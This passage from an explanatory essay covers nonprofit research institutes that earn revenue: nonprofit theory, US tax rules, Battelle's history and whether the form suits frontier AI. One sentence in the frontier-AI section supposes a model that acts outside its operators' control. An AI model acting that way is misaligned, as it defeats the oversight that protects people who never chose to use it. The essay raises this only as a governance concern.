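# Nonprofit research organisations that earn revenue, and whether the model suits frontier AI

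## What a nonprofit that earns revenue is

A nonprofit is an organisation that may not pay its earnings to the people who control it. Many nonprofits rely on gifts, but a large number earn revenue by selling something. Hospitals sell treatment and universities sell teaching. Some research institutes, such as Battelle in the United States and the Fraunhofer institutes in Germany, sell licences, technical services and contract research, which is research done for a paying client under an agreed scope. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also began as a nonprofit, in December 2015, and its later history has raised the question of whether the form suits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of training them. The answer depends on whether an organisation without owners can pay for that work, and on whether having no owners leads it to make safer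 decisions.

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it to the people who control it, such as its members, directors or officers. Lawyers and economists call this defining rule the nondistribution constraint. It does not require a nonprofit to break even, though people often think it does. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a law review essay on nonprofits that get most of their income from trade, point out that such organisations often take in more than they spend.

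Suppose two research institutes, one a nonprofit and the other owned by shareholders, each earn 100 in a year and spend 90. Both spend the 90 on much the same things, such as salaries, rent, equipment and electricity. The remaining 10 is the surplus. Directors of the shareholder-owned institute can use it to buy a new microscope, put it in the bank or cut next year's prices. They can also, after tax, pay it out as a dividend or use it to buy back shares. Even if they keep it all in the company, the shares should be worth more, and a shareholder who wants cash can sell some.

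The nonprofit's board can buy the microscope, bank the money or cut the price, and it can usually make grants to others who serve the same purpose. The nonprofit pays no dividends and has no shares to buy back. After twenty such years, it has put 200 into its work and its reserves, and none of that belongs to the founders, the directors or the staff.

The constraint leaves a gap, because a director who cannot take the surplus as a dividend may try to take it as salary. An institute that earns 100 and would otherwise spend 90 then spends 100 and has no surplus. Charity and tax law therefore limit pay as well as dividends.

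### Why buyers might prefer one

The standard explanation of why such bodies exist comes from the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann's article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (Yale Law Journal, 1980). Hansmann argued that competition disciplines a profit-seeking seller only if buyers can compare what different sellers offer, agree on terms, and check afterwards that they got what they paid for. Where buyers cannot do this, the seller can skimp and keep the savings. Hansmann called this contract failure.

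One of Hansmann's main examples is the nursing home. Residents are often too frail to judge their care, pursue a complaint or look for another home, and the insurer who pays the bill does not receive the care. In a nonprofit home, cutting the night staff still saves money, but the manager cannot keep the savings and so has much less to gain. Families who know this have some reason to trust a nonprofit home over a for-profit one. Hansmann accepted that a manager who cannot keep the savings may also be careless about costs, so he thought the nonprofit was better only where the buyer's protection is worth more than the waste.

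The theory fits gifts best. Hansmann (1996), in *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise*, describes a gift to Oxfam as a purchase on behalf of a stranger, in which the donor has almost no way to find out whether the goods arrived. Contract research falls somewhere between such a gift and an ordinary purchase. A company that orders a strength test on its own alloy can repeat the test, but a ministry that orders an opinion on whether a reactor is safe is buying judgement, and it may not be able to tell careful work from hurried work until something goes wrong.

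Hansmann classified nonprofits by income and by control. A donative nonprofit gets most of its income from gifts and grants, while a commercial one gets most of it from sales. These are ends of a scale. The Salvation Army is mainly donative but runs thrift shops, and hospitals depend mainly on fees but also receive gifts. A mutual nonprofit, such as a motoring club, has a board elected by its members or patrons, while an entrepreneurial one has a board that appoints its own successors. A research institute funded mostly by contracts and run by a self-appointing board is therefore both commercial and entrepreneurial. Its clients can take their business elsewhere, but neither they nor its donors can vote the board out.

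By 1996 Hansmann doubted part of his own theory. He still thought it explained donative nonprofits, but he saw little reason to believe that commercial nonprofits in health, education and care gave customers noticeably better quality than for-profit firms did at a similar price. He called the nondistribution constraint "a rather blunt instrument for consumer protection" and noted that regulation and reputation can serve the same purpose.

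To explain why commercial nonprofits are nonetheless so common, he suggested that some may be left over from a time when donations paid for hospitals, and that others may exist because of tax exemptions and subsidies. Early nineteenth-century savings banks were the only clear case he could name of commercial nonprofits arising because customers could not otherwise trust the seller. His evidence came from human services, so it applies to laboratories only by analogy. Still, the trust argument is weakest for the type of nonprofit that includes contract research institutes.

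### Costs, capital and oversight

Hansmann found that studies of human services had not clearly shown commercial nonprofits to be worse than for-profit firms at holding costs down. So there is little clear evidence for the oldest complaint against nonprofits, that nobody in them has much reason to save money because nobody can keep the savings. Hansmann's plausible explanation is that the managers of large companies seldom own them either, and that nonprofit managers want to keep their jobs and see their organisations grow.

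Access to capital is a more serious problem. A company that needs an expensive building or machine can sell shares, and the investors then carry the risk in return for a claim on later profits. A nonprofit can't sell such a claim, so it must rely on gifts, grants, loans and past surpluses. Hwang and Lund add that lenders can be irrationally hesitant to lend to nonprofits. As a result, according to Hansmann, nonprofits in the human services enter or expand slowly when demand rises quickly, and for-profit firms fill the gap.

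Nonprofits are also slow to shrink. Hansmann gives the example of two hospitals that each own plant and equipment worth $100 million and pay tax at 50%.

- The investor-owned hospital earns $15 million and keeps $7.5 million after tax. That return of 7.5% matches what its investors could get elsewhere, so it has no reason to grow or shrink.
- The nonprofit hospital is less efficient. It earns $6 million and keeps $3 million, a return of 3%.

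Investors would normally sell a hospital that returned 3%. The nonprofit has no investors, so its managers can put the $3 million into new wards and expand by up to 3% a year. In time it may drive the better-run hospital out of business. Hansmann concluded that nonprofits can act as "traps for capital", slow to raise it and slow to release it. This can help research, because no investor can press a laboratory to close a project that may take thirty years, but it also protects a laboratory that has run out of ideas.

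The last complaint is that nonprofit managers are poorly supervised. Agency costs are the losses that arise when managers serve themselves instead of the people they work for. Shareholders have their own money at stake and can limit these losses by voting directors out or suing them. Nonprofit directors owe legal duties too, but few people have a reason to enforce them, and donors may not be paying attention. Enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who supervises charities, and Hwang and Lund describe these offices as short of both resources and incentives.

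When an attorney general steps in, the result can be hard to judge. The Hershey Trust controls the American chocolate maker Hershey and funds a school for low-income children. In 2002 it negotiated a $12.5 billion offer for its stake, at a 42% premium for shareholders. Pennsylvania's attorney general asked a court to stop the sale because it could devastate the town of Hershey, where about 6,200 people worked for the company. A judge temporarily blocked the deal, and the trust abandoned it. Whether this was good oversight depends on whether the trustees' duty to the school outweighed the interests of the town.

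### Purpose in place of shareholders

These complaints have not driven nonprofits out of the market. Only 1,214 of the 6,093 hospitals in the United States are for-profit. Hwang and Lund think that contract failure cannot be the whole explanation, because charities also control successful firms whose customers can easily judge the goods. A foundation owns 99.9% of the German car-parts maker Mahle, and another group of foundations stands behind IKEA. The theory also fails to explain some for-profit businesses. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise*, a short summary of their argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that most dental practices are for-profit, although few patients can assess a filling.

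Hwang and Lund propose that a purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve elsewhere, in part by guiding managers' decisions. Most American states require a nonprofit to state its purpose, and its directors owe a duty of obedience to that purpose as well as the usual duties of care and loyalty. Hwang and Lund give the example of Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company under charitable control, which expanded its repair and second-hand business knowing that this would reduce sales of new clothes.

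People who believe in an organisation's aim may work harder for it and accept lower pay. The nondistribution constraint makes the aim easier to believe in, because profit from their extra work cannot be paid out as dividends. Bonuses tied to a share price can even weaken the wish to do the job well. Hansmann treated the constraint as a reassurance to buyers, and Hwang and Lund's main addition is to treat it as a reassurance to employees as well.

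Committed staff may then also enforce the mission. Hwang and Lund's main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 730 of some 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave, and the board brought him back. Hwang and Lund read this as employees correcting a board that had endangered the mission. The episode is weak evidence for that reading because staff could hold equity in OpenAI's for-profit arm. They therefore had a financial reason to sign as well as a commitment to the mission, and the episode doesn't show which motivated them.

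The statistical evidence has a similar weakness. Hwang and Lund cite a study of nearly 500,000 people in 429 firms, which linked a clear sense of purpose to better accounting results and stock performance. Firms with stock performance have shareholders, so the study supports the value of purpose without showing that a company must give up its owners to get it. Much of the case against Hansmann also rests on firms like Mahle, which are companies with a charity as their shareholder. They show that a charity can be a good owner, but not that an organisation does well with no owner.

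Hwang and Lund present the theory only as a description of why some nonprofits thrive, and they concede that freedom from shareholders can protect inefficiency as easily as it protects a mission. They think a pure nonprofit best suits a business that has low margins and doesn't need much startup capital, such as a school or a maker of generic drugs.

### The alternatives

A nonprofit that needs more capital than gifts and loans provide can set up a controlled subsidiary, a taxable company whose board the nonprofit appoints. The subsidiary can sell shares to outside investors while the nonprofit parent keeps control. If the parent holds 60% of the shares, it receives 60% of any after-tax payout and must use that money for its purpose. Investors receive the other 40% and may spend it as they please, because the nondistribution constraint binds only the parent.

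A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. It can pay dividends. Under the law of Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the benefit. The AI developer Anthropic is a PBC with an added safeguard, a trust whose independent trustees help choose the board. Hwang and Lund doubt that the trustees could resist large investors, because a supermajority of shareholders could rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. They judged this arrangement less able to put safety before profit than OpenAI's structure at the time, which OpenAI has since changed.

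Governments can also do the work themselves. Hansmann thought public institutions had one advantage over subsidised nonprofits, which is that a government can expand them quickly when it wants more of a service and shrink them more easily when it wants less.

| Form | Who chooses the board | Where a surplus can go | Main source of large sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit that earns revenue | The board itself, or members | Back into the purpose | Gifts, grants, loans, past surpluses |
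| Nonprofit with a controlled subsidiary | The parent chooses the subsidiary's board | The parent's part to its purpose, the rest to investors | Shares in the subsidiary |
| PBC | Shareholders, unless the charter gives others a say | Reinvestment or shareholders | Shares |
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Reinvestment or shareholders | Shares |
| Government laboratory | The government, or a contractor that it hires | The laboratory's work or the state | Taxes |

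Frontier AI is hard to fit into any of these forms because it is both expensive and dangerous. To train a frontier model, a developer runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well. The developer then trains it further on tasks and feedback, tests it for harmful abilities, and pays for more chips to run it for users. It spends much of this money before the first customer pays, which is the pattern a pure nonprofit finds hardest to finance. Hwang and Lund therefore group AI developers with drug companies, as businesses that may do best when a charity holds control and investors supply the capital. The danger is a reason to limit investors' influence. A model that can help with a cyberattack, or that acts outside its operators' control, can harm people who never bought anything from its developer. Neither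 they nor the customers can easily see whether the developer cut a test short to launch a month earlier. Hansmann's reasoning gives some grounds for preferring a developer whose managers cannot keep the profit from launching early, although a nonprofit that depends on sales also loses income when it launches late.

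## The legal rules on income, pay, subsidiaries and assets

An American research nonprofit must follow both state and federal law. The state charters it and imposes the nondistribution constraint. *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) traces this constraint to state corporation statutes or, for a charity set up as a trust, to trust law. The federal government exempts the nonprofit from income tax if it qualifies as a 501(c)(3) organisation, meaning a nonprofit with a charitable, scientific, educational or similar purpose. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, decides whether it qualifies. Most detailed rules on sales, pay and subsidiaries come from tax law.

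The IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), also known as Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1, sets out the basic conditions. A charity must operate "exclusively" for its exempt purposes, which in practice means primarily. Only an insubstantial part of its activity may fall outside those purposes, though the regulation gives no percentage. A charity may run a business as a substantial part of its work if the business furthers its exempt purposes and the charity's main aim is not to carry on an unrelated business.

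### When research counts as science

Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* notes that there is little guidance on the word "scientific" and asks only whether an activity is scientific, whether it is research, and whether it serves the public interest. Both applied and basic work can qualify. However, the IRS regulation excludes from research what companies do in the ordinary course of business, such as routinely testing materials or designing equipment and buildings. A laboratory that checks each batch of a client's steel against a published standard is testing, but if it investigates why that steel cracks in the cold, it is probably doing research.

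It can be hard to tell exempt research from ordinary commercial testing. In *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), the IRS ruled that an organisation's clinical drug tests for manufacturers were ordinary commercial testing because they mainly benefited the manufacturers, even though scientific and medical journals published the results. A nonprofit that developers pay to test their AI models before launch could face the same objection. It might instead claim the exempt purpose of "testing for public safety", which covers checks on whether consumer products are safe. However, donors can't deduct gifts to an organisation that qualifies only on that ground.

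Research must also serve the public interest, and it can do so in any of these ways:

- The institute makes the results, including any patents, available to the public on equal terms.
- It does the work for the US government or for a state or local government.
- It directs the work toward a public benefit, such as educating students, publishing findings, curing a disease or bringing industry to a region.

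Research for the government qualifies as charitable even if nobody outside the government ever sees it, so a charity can do classified weapons research. Research for a company can also qualify, and the company may own the patents. Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), which the agency's *Audit Technique Guide* summarises, a charity doing commercially sponsored research must publish the findings promptly, though it may wait for as long as the sponsor reasonably needs to secure its rights. If the charity withholds the findings much longer, the research becomes an unrelated business.

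An institute loses its standing as a scientific organisation if it works only for the people or companies that created it, unless they are charities themselves. It also loses that standing if it keeps more than a small part of its patents, copyrights, processes or formulae without making them available to the public. It may grant one company an exclusive licence only if there is no other practicable way to put the invention to public use, as with a drug that no manufacturer would take through trials without exclusivity.

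This openness rule is awkward for frontier AI developers, who may want to keep a model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces) away from criminals. The rule has no exception for results that would be dangerous to release. A developer could argue that selling access to every customer on the same terms makes the model available. It could also claim exemption as a charitable or educational body, because one valid exempt purpose is enough. It is uncertain how the IRS would rule on either argument.

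The IRS audit guide tells auditors to look for signs that an institute really serves one firm, such as the firm commissioning nearly all the projects, giving large sums every year, or sharing directors, staff and offices with the institute. An AI nonprofit that depends on a single technology company for money and computers would have to answer questions about these ties.

### Which income is taxed

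In the 1940s the profits of the C. F. Mueller pasta company went to New York University's law school, and in 1951 a federal appeals court held that this made the company exempt from tax (Bucholtz, 2009, *Doing Well By Doing Good and Vice Versa*). Congress had already closed this route for later years by introducing the unrelated business income tax in 1950. It applies to a charity's income from regular trade that does not itself serve the charity's purpose, even if the profit is spent on a good cause.

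The IRS's *Publication 598*, the agency's guide to the tax, explains the test with examples. A hospital auxiliary that runs a sandwich stand for two weeks at a state fair isn't trading regularly, while a charity that opens a commercial car park every Saturday is. A research body with an experimental dairy herd can sell the milk without tax, but if it turns the milk into ice cream and pastries, it has usually started an unrelated business. A respected biology institute that sells endorsements of laboratory equipment pays tax on the fees, because endorsements don't advance biology. If a charity conducts a related activity on a larger scale than its purpose reasonably requires, the excess also counts as unrelated.

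A charity organised as a corporation pays federal tax on its profit from unrelated business at the ordinary corporate rate of 21%. Since 2018 it has had to work out that profit separately for each business, so a loss on a software service can't reduce the tax on a profitable testing laboratory.

Several kinds of income escape the tax even when the activity behind them is unrelated. Section 512(b), which GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code* reproduces, excludes dividends, interest, royalties and most rent from land and buildings. The exclusion can fail if the charity borrowed to buy the asset that produces the income. Section 512(b) also excludes some research income, and here the type of institution matters:

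- Any charity can exclude income from research for US federal, state or local government.
- A university or hospital can exclude income from research for any client.
- An organisation that mainly does fundamental research and makes its results freely available can also exclude income from research for any client.

An independent institute that does applied research for companies has no blanket exclusion for that income. If a carmaker orders the same confidential battery study from a university and from an independent institute, the university can exclude the fee, but the institute will probably owe tax on its profit unless it can show that the study serves its public purpose. Agreeing to a client's request for secrecy therefore weakens the institute's tax position.

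An institute can usually afford the tax on unrelated profit, since a taxable competitor pays the same rate. The greater risk is losing its tax exemption entirely, which happens if the business becomes its primary purpose. The IRS weighs all the circumstances, including the size of the business and of the charitable work, so a growing institute can't know exactly where the limit is.

### Pay

A nonprofit may pay reasonable salaries, including to the people who control it. It may not let its income or assets pass to insiders in other ways, which tax law calls private inurement.

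The law defines reasonable pay as what similar organisations, including for-profit companies, would pay for similar work in similar circumstances. A board gets the benefit of the doubt if members with no stake in the decision approve the pay, rely on evidence of what others earn, and record their reasons at the time. An AI nonprofit could therefore justify paying a researcher $2 million a year if companies would pay the same. The test limits favours to insiders but doesn't hold down pay across a field, because the limit rises when companies raise salaries.

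A charity hiring in an expensive market also can't offer staff shares in itself, as a start-up would. Under section 4960, it owes a 21% tax on most pay above $1 million a year, so a $3 million salary costs it another $420,000. The tax originally covered a charity's five best-paid employees, but for tax years beginning after 2025 it covers all employees.

Until 1996 the IRS could do little about excessive pay except revoke the charity's exemption, which punished the charity and left the insider with the money. Section 4958 now taxes the insider. If a director does work worth $400,000 and receives $600,000, she must return the extra $200,000 with interest and pay a 25% tax on the $200,000, which is $50,000. If she does not return the extra pay in time, she owes a further 200% tax, which is $400,000. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can also owe a smaller tax.

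Revocation is still possible, and the IRS regulation gives examples of when it is likely. In one, a museum loses its exemption after local art dealers take over its board and spend much of its income on the dealers' own pictures, at inflated prices. In another, a charity sells a building too cheaply to its chief executive's company. It keeps its exemption because its board finds the mistake before the IRS opens an examination, dismisses him, hires lawyers to recover the money and tightens its procedures. A charity that repays only after the IRS has found the problem can't rely on the repayment alone.

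### Subsidiaries and joint ventures

When a charity moves a business into a controlled subsidiary, the subsidiary pays corporate tax and the charity receives its dividends tax-free. The move also makes outside investment possible, keeps a growing business from overwhelming the parent's charitable work, and generally protects the parent from the subsidiary's debts. Cordes and Steuerle (2008) note in *The Undivided Self* that a group of linked organisations can legally divide its costs and income to reduce its tax.

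A subsidiary could reduce its tax by paying its parent a large royalty or large interest, which the subsidiary would deduct and the parent would exclude from its taxable income. To prevent this, section 512(b)(13) generally requires a parent that owns more than half of the subsidiary to treat such a payment as unrelated income to the extent that it reduced the subsidiary's taxable profit. A parent with a smaller stake can still exclude the royalty, so a charity that keeps a majority gives up this tax advantage.

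Partnerships raise a harder problem. A partnership pays no income tax itself, and tax law treats its activities as the partners' own. If a charity puts everything it has into a partnership with investors, the partnership's business becomes the charity's own. The charity can then lose its tax exemption if the investors can steer that business toward profit.

Nonprofit hospitals faced this issue in the 1990s. *Whole Hospital Joint Ventures*, an IRS staff article, describes a rapid increase in their deals with for-profit chains. The IRS responded in *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) with two hypothetical hospitals, each of which forms a limited liability company with a for-profit partner. Reed Smith (1998) explains that tax law treats each company as a partnership, and that each hospital plans to spend its share of the income on grants for local health care.

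In the IRS ruling, the hospital that keeps its exemption appoints three of the venture's five directors. The venture's founding documents put the community's health ahead of the owners' financial interests, and an independent firm manages it. The hospital that loses its exemption appoints only half of the directors, its venture has no such documents, and it accepts a subsidiary of its partner as manager. Both hospitals use the money for the same kind of charitable grants, so only the difference in control can explain the outcome. FindLaw's *The IRS Warning to Tax-Exempt Hospitals on Alliances* summarises the ruling as requiring more than 50% control and putting charity ahead of profit.

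The IRS applied the same reasoning to Redlands Surgical Services, a California nonprofit whose only activity was a share in a surgery partnership. According to California Healthline's *Hospital Joint Ventures*, the IRS objected that the partnership's 50-50 governance did not put charitable services first. Mondaq's *Appellate Court Rejects Joint Venture Appeal* reports that the Tax Court upheld the refusal of exemption in 1999 and that Redlands lost its appeal. But in 2004 a Texas hospital that shared control equally with its partner persuaded a jury that it should keep its exemption.

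The IRS was more lenient when the venture was a small part of the charity's work. In Revenue Ruling 2004-51, a university and a company that makes interactive video each own half of a venture that trains teachers and appoint half of its directors. The university alone approves the curriculum, instructors and standards for passing, while the company chooses the locations and technical staff. The university keeps its exemption and pays no tax on its share because it controls everything that makes the venture educational. A research body might use a similar structure, giving investors half of a venture but keeping decisions on safety and publication for itself.

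These control rules apply to partnerships. Tax law normally treats a corporation as separate from its shareholders, so a charity can hold a minority of a corporation's shares as an investment without losing its exemption. A research body that turns a partnership into a corporation may therefore no longer have a tax reason to keep control. It still has a duty under state law to its charitable purpose.

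Private foundations face stricter limits on owning companies. Tax law divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities, which have broad public support or belong to a favoured type such as schools, and private foundations, which usually depend on one donor, one family or an endowment. Under section 4943, a private foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting shares, or 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company. A foundation that receives a larger stake as a gift usually has five years to sell the excess. Congress wanted to stop families from using foundations to keep control of their firms. As a result, an American private foundation usually can't own a company the way the German foundation behind Mahle does.

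There are a few exceptions. The foundation may own a business closely related to its charitable work. Since 2018 it may also own all of a company's voting shares if it did not buy them, the company gives its profits to charity, and independent people run the company. The 2018 exception does not allow outside investors to hold voting shares, so a nonprofit that wants to control an investor-funded AI developer has good reason to remain a public charity.

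### Charitable assets and who can sue

Under the IRS regulation, an organisation can qualify for tax exemption only if its remaining assets would go to an exempt purpose or to government when it dissolves, and never to its members or shareholders. State law applies a similar rule when a charity sells assets or converts into a for-profit company. A charity can sell a laboratory to a company, but it must receive fair value and use the money for a charitable purpose.

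The law protects the value of a nonprofit's property, but the laboratory itself can still pass to private owners. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit business in the 1990s, the state required it to endow two health foundations with roughly $3 billion. If a research organisation is valuable because it controls how a technology develops, cash may be a poor replacement for that control.

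Valuation is the usual difficulty in a conversion. The managers who negotiate the price for the charity often expect jobs or shares in the new company, and there may be no rival bidder. An institute with an unproven invention could be worth very little or a great deal, and if the estimate is too low, the new owners gain the difference. States oversee conversions differently. A California charity generally has to notify the attorney general at least 20 days before it sells substantially all of its assets, and some states require official approval for certain conversions, especially of hospitals.

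If directors accept too little, there are no shareholders to sue them. The institute's clients can sue over their own contracts but normally not over how it uses its surplus. Medical or safety research is meant to benefit the public at large, and courts generally refuse to hear someone whose stake is no greater than everyone else's. English law therefore let the Crown's attorney general defend charities on the public's behalf. American states inherited this arrangement, so the task falls mainly to their attorneys general.

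Directors can usually sue other directors, as can any members with voting rights. Some donors can enforce conditions they attached to a gift. The IRS can tax insiders or withdraw an exemption, but it can't replace a board or rewrite a sale, and withdrawing the exemption also hurts the charity's beneficiaries. Hansmann argued in 1981 for giving patrons, his term for a nonprofit's donors and customers, the right to sue. That would add enforcers with a personal interest in good service, but it would also expose boards to suits from disappointed clients and from donors who dislike a lawful decision.

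Attorneys general have the most influence when a charity needs them to approve a deal, or at least not to object. OpenAI negotiated with two of them before its recapitalisation. They have much less influence over ordinary decisions, because courts generally defer to directors who acted honestly and took reasonable care. An attorney general can therefore challenge a sale to insiders at a low price far more easily than a decision to test a model for four weeks instead of eight. It can also be unclear what a charity must do with money it keeps. Battelle, for example, was involved in a long dispute over its duty to give away part of its income.

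### An institute that earns $100 million

The table covers a hypothetical 501(c)(3) research institute that earns $100 million in a year from four sources. It uses the federal tax rate of 21% and ignores state taxes.

| Income | Amount | Likely federal tax on the institute | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government research contracts | $50 million | None | Routine testing, or a foreign client |
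| Patent royalties | $15 million | None | Services sold along with the licence |
| Paid access to software | $25 million | None if related; about $2.5 million if unrelated | The product's link to the research, and its scale |
| Dividends from a subsidiary | $10 million | None | Shares bought with borrowed money |

The government contracts are the safest. Research for a US public body counts as work in the public interest, and section 512(b) separately excludes the income. If $5 million of the $50 million pays for routine inspection of equipment, that work isn't research, and the institute would have to show that the inspections serve its purpose in some other way. The exclusion doesn't cover research for foreign governments.

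The patent royalties are also fairly safe from tax as long as the institute licenses the patents and does little else. IRS Publication 598 does not treat payment for personal services as a royalty, so the institute should price engineering help separately and expect the IRS to ask whether the help is related to its purpose. Licensing most of its patents exclusively without needing to may breach the openness rule and endanger the institute's exemption, even if the royalties are untaxed.

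The tax treatment of paid access to software is the most uncertain, and Publication 598 has no example of it. Suppose the institute trains an AI model as part of its research and charges customers to use it over the internet. It can compare this to selling milk from the experimental herd. The IRS could reply that a polished service, with a sales team and products for particular industries, is closer to selling ice cream made from that milk. It could also accept a small service as related and treat anything beyond that as an unrelated business.

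The institute might call the fees royalties for the use of a copyrighted work. That would be plausible if customers received a licensed copy of the software, but less so if the institute runs the model on its own computers, because customers are then paying largely for a service.

If the IRS treats all the access as unrelated, the institute pays tax only on the profit, not on the full $25 million. If servers, customer support and sales staff cost $13 million, the taxable profit is about $12 million and the tax about $2.5 million. The institute generally can't deduct what it spent on the research that produced the model, because that was an exempt activity. Research may be an AI developer's largest cost, so the developer could owe tax on a service that loses money once research is counted.

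The institute owes no tax on the dividends, but to distribute $10 million the subsidiary had to earn about $12.7 million and pay $2.7 million in tax. If the institute owns more than half of the subsidiary, having the subsidiary pay it the whole $12.7 million as a royalty instead would shift the same $2.7 million tax bill to the institute.

The institute is unlikely to lose its exemption over software that brings in $25 million, but it might if the same service brought in $300 million and the IRS considered it unrelated to the institute's exempt purpose. The IRS's view could also affect whether the institute is a public charity. Under one common test, related fees from many small customers count as public support, while dividends, royalties and unrelated profit together must not exceed a third of total support. If the institute failed this test and did not qualify as a public charity another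 way, it would become a private foundation, and section 4943 could then force it to sell most of its subsidiary.

### Britain and Germany

In Britain a nonprofit research body often takes the form of a company limited by guarantee. It has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises a small sum, often £1, toward its debts if it fails. This form does not itself forbid distributions, so the company's articles must. If the company is also a charity, it gets tax relief and its assets must stay in charitable use. In England and Wales a specialist public regulator, the Charity Commission, supervises charities, while in America attorneys general's offices do so alongside many other duties. The Commission's resources are limited too.

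British charities, like American ones, commonly put unrelated trade into a subsidiary. A British subsidiary can give its entire profit to the charity and deduct the gift from its taxable profit. An American subsidiary can generally deduct gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income, so most of its profit is taxed before it reaches the parent. The British rule favours charities that rely on trading income, but a subsidiary that gives away all its profit has none left to invest in growth.

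A community interest company, a British form available since 2005, has features of both a charity and a business. Its assets are locked to a community purpose, and a dedicated regulator oversees it. If it has shares, it can pay private investors dividends totalling up to 35% of its distributable profits. It gets no charitable tax relief. Investors can't share in the growth of the company's assets, because on winding up they receive at most what they paid for their shares. The form therefore suits a small technical service better than a laboratory that needs billions.

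In Germany, nonprofit status is a tax status that an association, a foundation or a limited company can hold. The organisation may not distribute profits to its members and must generally spend its income within two years after the year it was received, although it can build reserves for a definite project. The spending deadline means that money is used for the work, but it makes saving for an uncertain opportunity harder. If the organisation removes the clause that commits its assets to its purpose, the tax office can claim up to ten years of back taxes.

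German law lets a research institute treat research for industry as part of its tax-exempt work, even when a company pays for a specific result, as long as the institute gets most of its funding from grants or its own investments. The exemption doesn't cover routine application of settled knowledge, project administration or trade without a link to research. A German institute can therefore do applied work for a carmaker on terms that an independent American institute might have to defend.

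## Battelle and SRI: research sold by contract

Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit in Columbus, Ohio, has sold research for nearly a century and has never had shareholders. In the year to September 2024 it took in $13.3 billion, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*, almost all of it from the US government. SRI International, in California, does similar work on a much smaller scale and regularly turns its research into companies.

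Battelle began with a steel family's fortune. The institute's own history, *Science Serving Human Needs, A History of Battelle Memorial Institute* (1978), describes how Gordon Battelle paid for a professor's experiments on mining waste and saw them lead to a commercial process. In 1920 he wrote a will that left much of his estate to a new research institute. He died in 1923 and his mother two years later, and their gifts totalled about $3.5 million. Hansmann would call the institute commercial, because it sells its research, and entrepreneurial, because the will called for a board of trustees that would choose its own successors.

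Battelle opened its laboratory in October 1929 with about 30 staff. The Depression had begun, and most companies saw little use for outside scientists. Clyde Williams, who became director in 1934, sought out clients. By 1957 Battelle was spending just over $25 million a year on research, about seven times the founding gifts, and clients were paying for most of it.

Sherwood Fawcett, a later president of Battelle, described its contract research for industry as "inventing to order" in material he sent to a congressman (*Letter from Sherwood L. Fawcett to Robert W. Kastenmeier*, 1980). In the 1960s Battelle cut the time a clothing manufacturer needed to make a pair of shoulder pads from two minutes to 18 seconds. It also studied coin materials for the US Treasury, which adopted its recommendation of a copper core with a copper-nickel coating.

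### Xerography

Battelle's largest financial success began outside this system. Chester Carlson, a patent attorney, made the first xerographic copy in Queens, New York, in October 1938, in what Xerox's *The Story of Xerography* describes as a makeshift laboratory. His process uses a plate that holds an electric charge in the dark and loses it in the light. When an image of a page falls on the plate, only the dark parts, such as the letters, stay charged. Powder sticks to those parts, moves to paper and melts into place.

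Carlson offered the idea to more than 20 companies between 1938 and 1944, and none took it. Then Russell Dayton, a Battelle employee, visited him about an unrelated patent and became interested. Myers, a scientist who joined Xerox in 1964 and worked with people from both organisations, explains in *Xerography* that Battelle did not normally fund outside inventors' ideas. It made an exception for Carlson and agreed in 1944 to develop the process in return for a share of future revenue, much as a venture capital firm might do today.

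Battelle's scientists replaced Carlson's sulphur plate with one made of selenium and invented the devices that charge it, along with better ways to apply the powder and fix it to the page. Gasbarre estimates in *Battelle Memorial Institute, Inc*, a company history, that Battelle and Carlson put in hundreds of thousands of dollars over more than five years, a small part of the total cost. In December 1946 Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper in Rochester, New York, agreed to pay for further research in exchange for the chance to sell the product. It later spent $12.5 million on the first highly successful copier, the 914 of 1959. According to Myers, that was all of its profit for a decade, and the company borrowed more. If the machine had failed, Haloid would have failed too. Battelle, a nonprofit, found the invention and made it work, but Haloid, a for-profit company, took the larger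 risk of bringing it to market.

In the early 1960s Battelle sold its xerography patents to Haloid, which became Xerox, and took shares as payment. Gasbarre describes Haloid as short of cash at the time. Xerox's revenue then grew by 44% a year for a decade, to more than $1.5 billion. By the early 1970s Battelle's investments, including holdings other than Xerox, were worth more than $225 million, about 64 times the founding gifts without adjusting for inflation. A 5% margin on an ordinary contract for the same early research would have earned Battelle a few tens of thousands of dollars at most.

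The shares gave Battelle money to spend on research that no client had ordered, which contract fees had not. In 1966 it started a fellowship programme with $1.5 million a year, which grew to $5 million. It also moved into oceanography, health care and urban problems, and in 1973 it began an energy programme shortly before the oil embargo. By 1974 it was spending about $10 million a year of its own money on research and education. Clients paid it $173 million for research in 1975, so even at its richest Battelle chose only a small part of its own work.

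Battelle tried to repeat its success with Xerox through two subsidiaries. One of them sold Unirad, a maker of ultrasound equipment, at a profit in 1976. But according to the 1978 history, nobody in Battelle's management was optimistic enough to predict "another Xerox". One such success in half a century is a poor basis for planning an institute's income.

### The dispute over Gordon Battelle's will

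In March 1969 the Ohio attorney general went to court over how Battelle was using its money. The case raised two issues.

- **Scope.** Gasbarre quotes the will as supporting research and invention connected with "the metallurgy of coal, iron, steel, zinc and their allied industries". By 1969 Battelle was working in fields far from metals, such as oceanography.
- **Giving.** The attorney general argued that the will required Battelle to distribute money to other charities. The trustees read the will as allowing them to spend investment income on Battelle's own research.

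The two sides disagreed about which charitable use the founder had wanted. Battelle's history, which is naturally sympathetic to the trustees, mentions no claim that insiders had enriched themselves.

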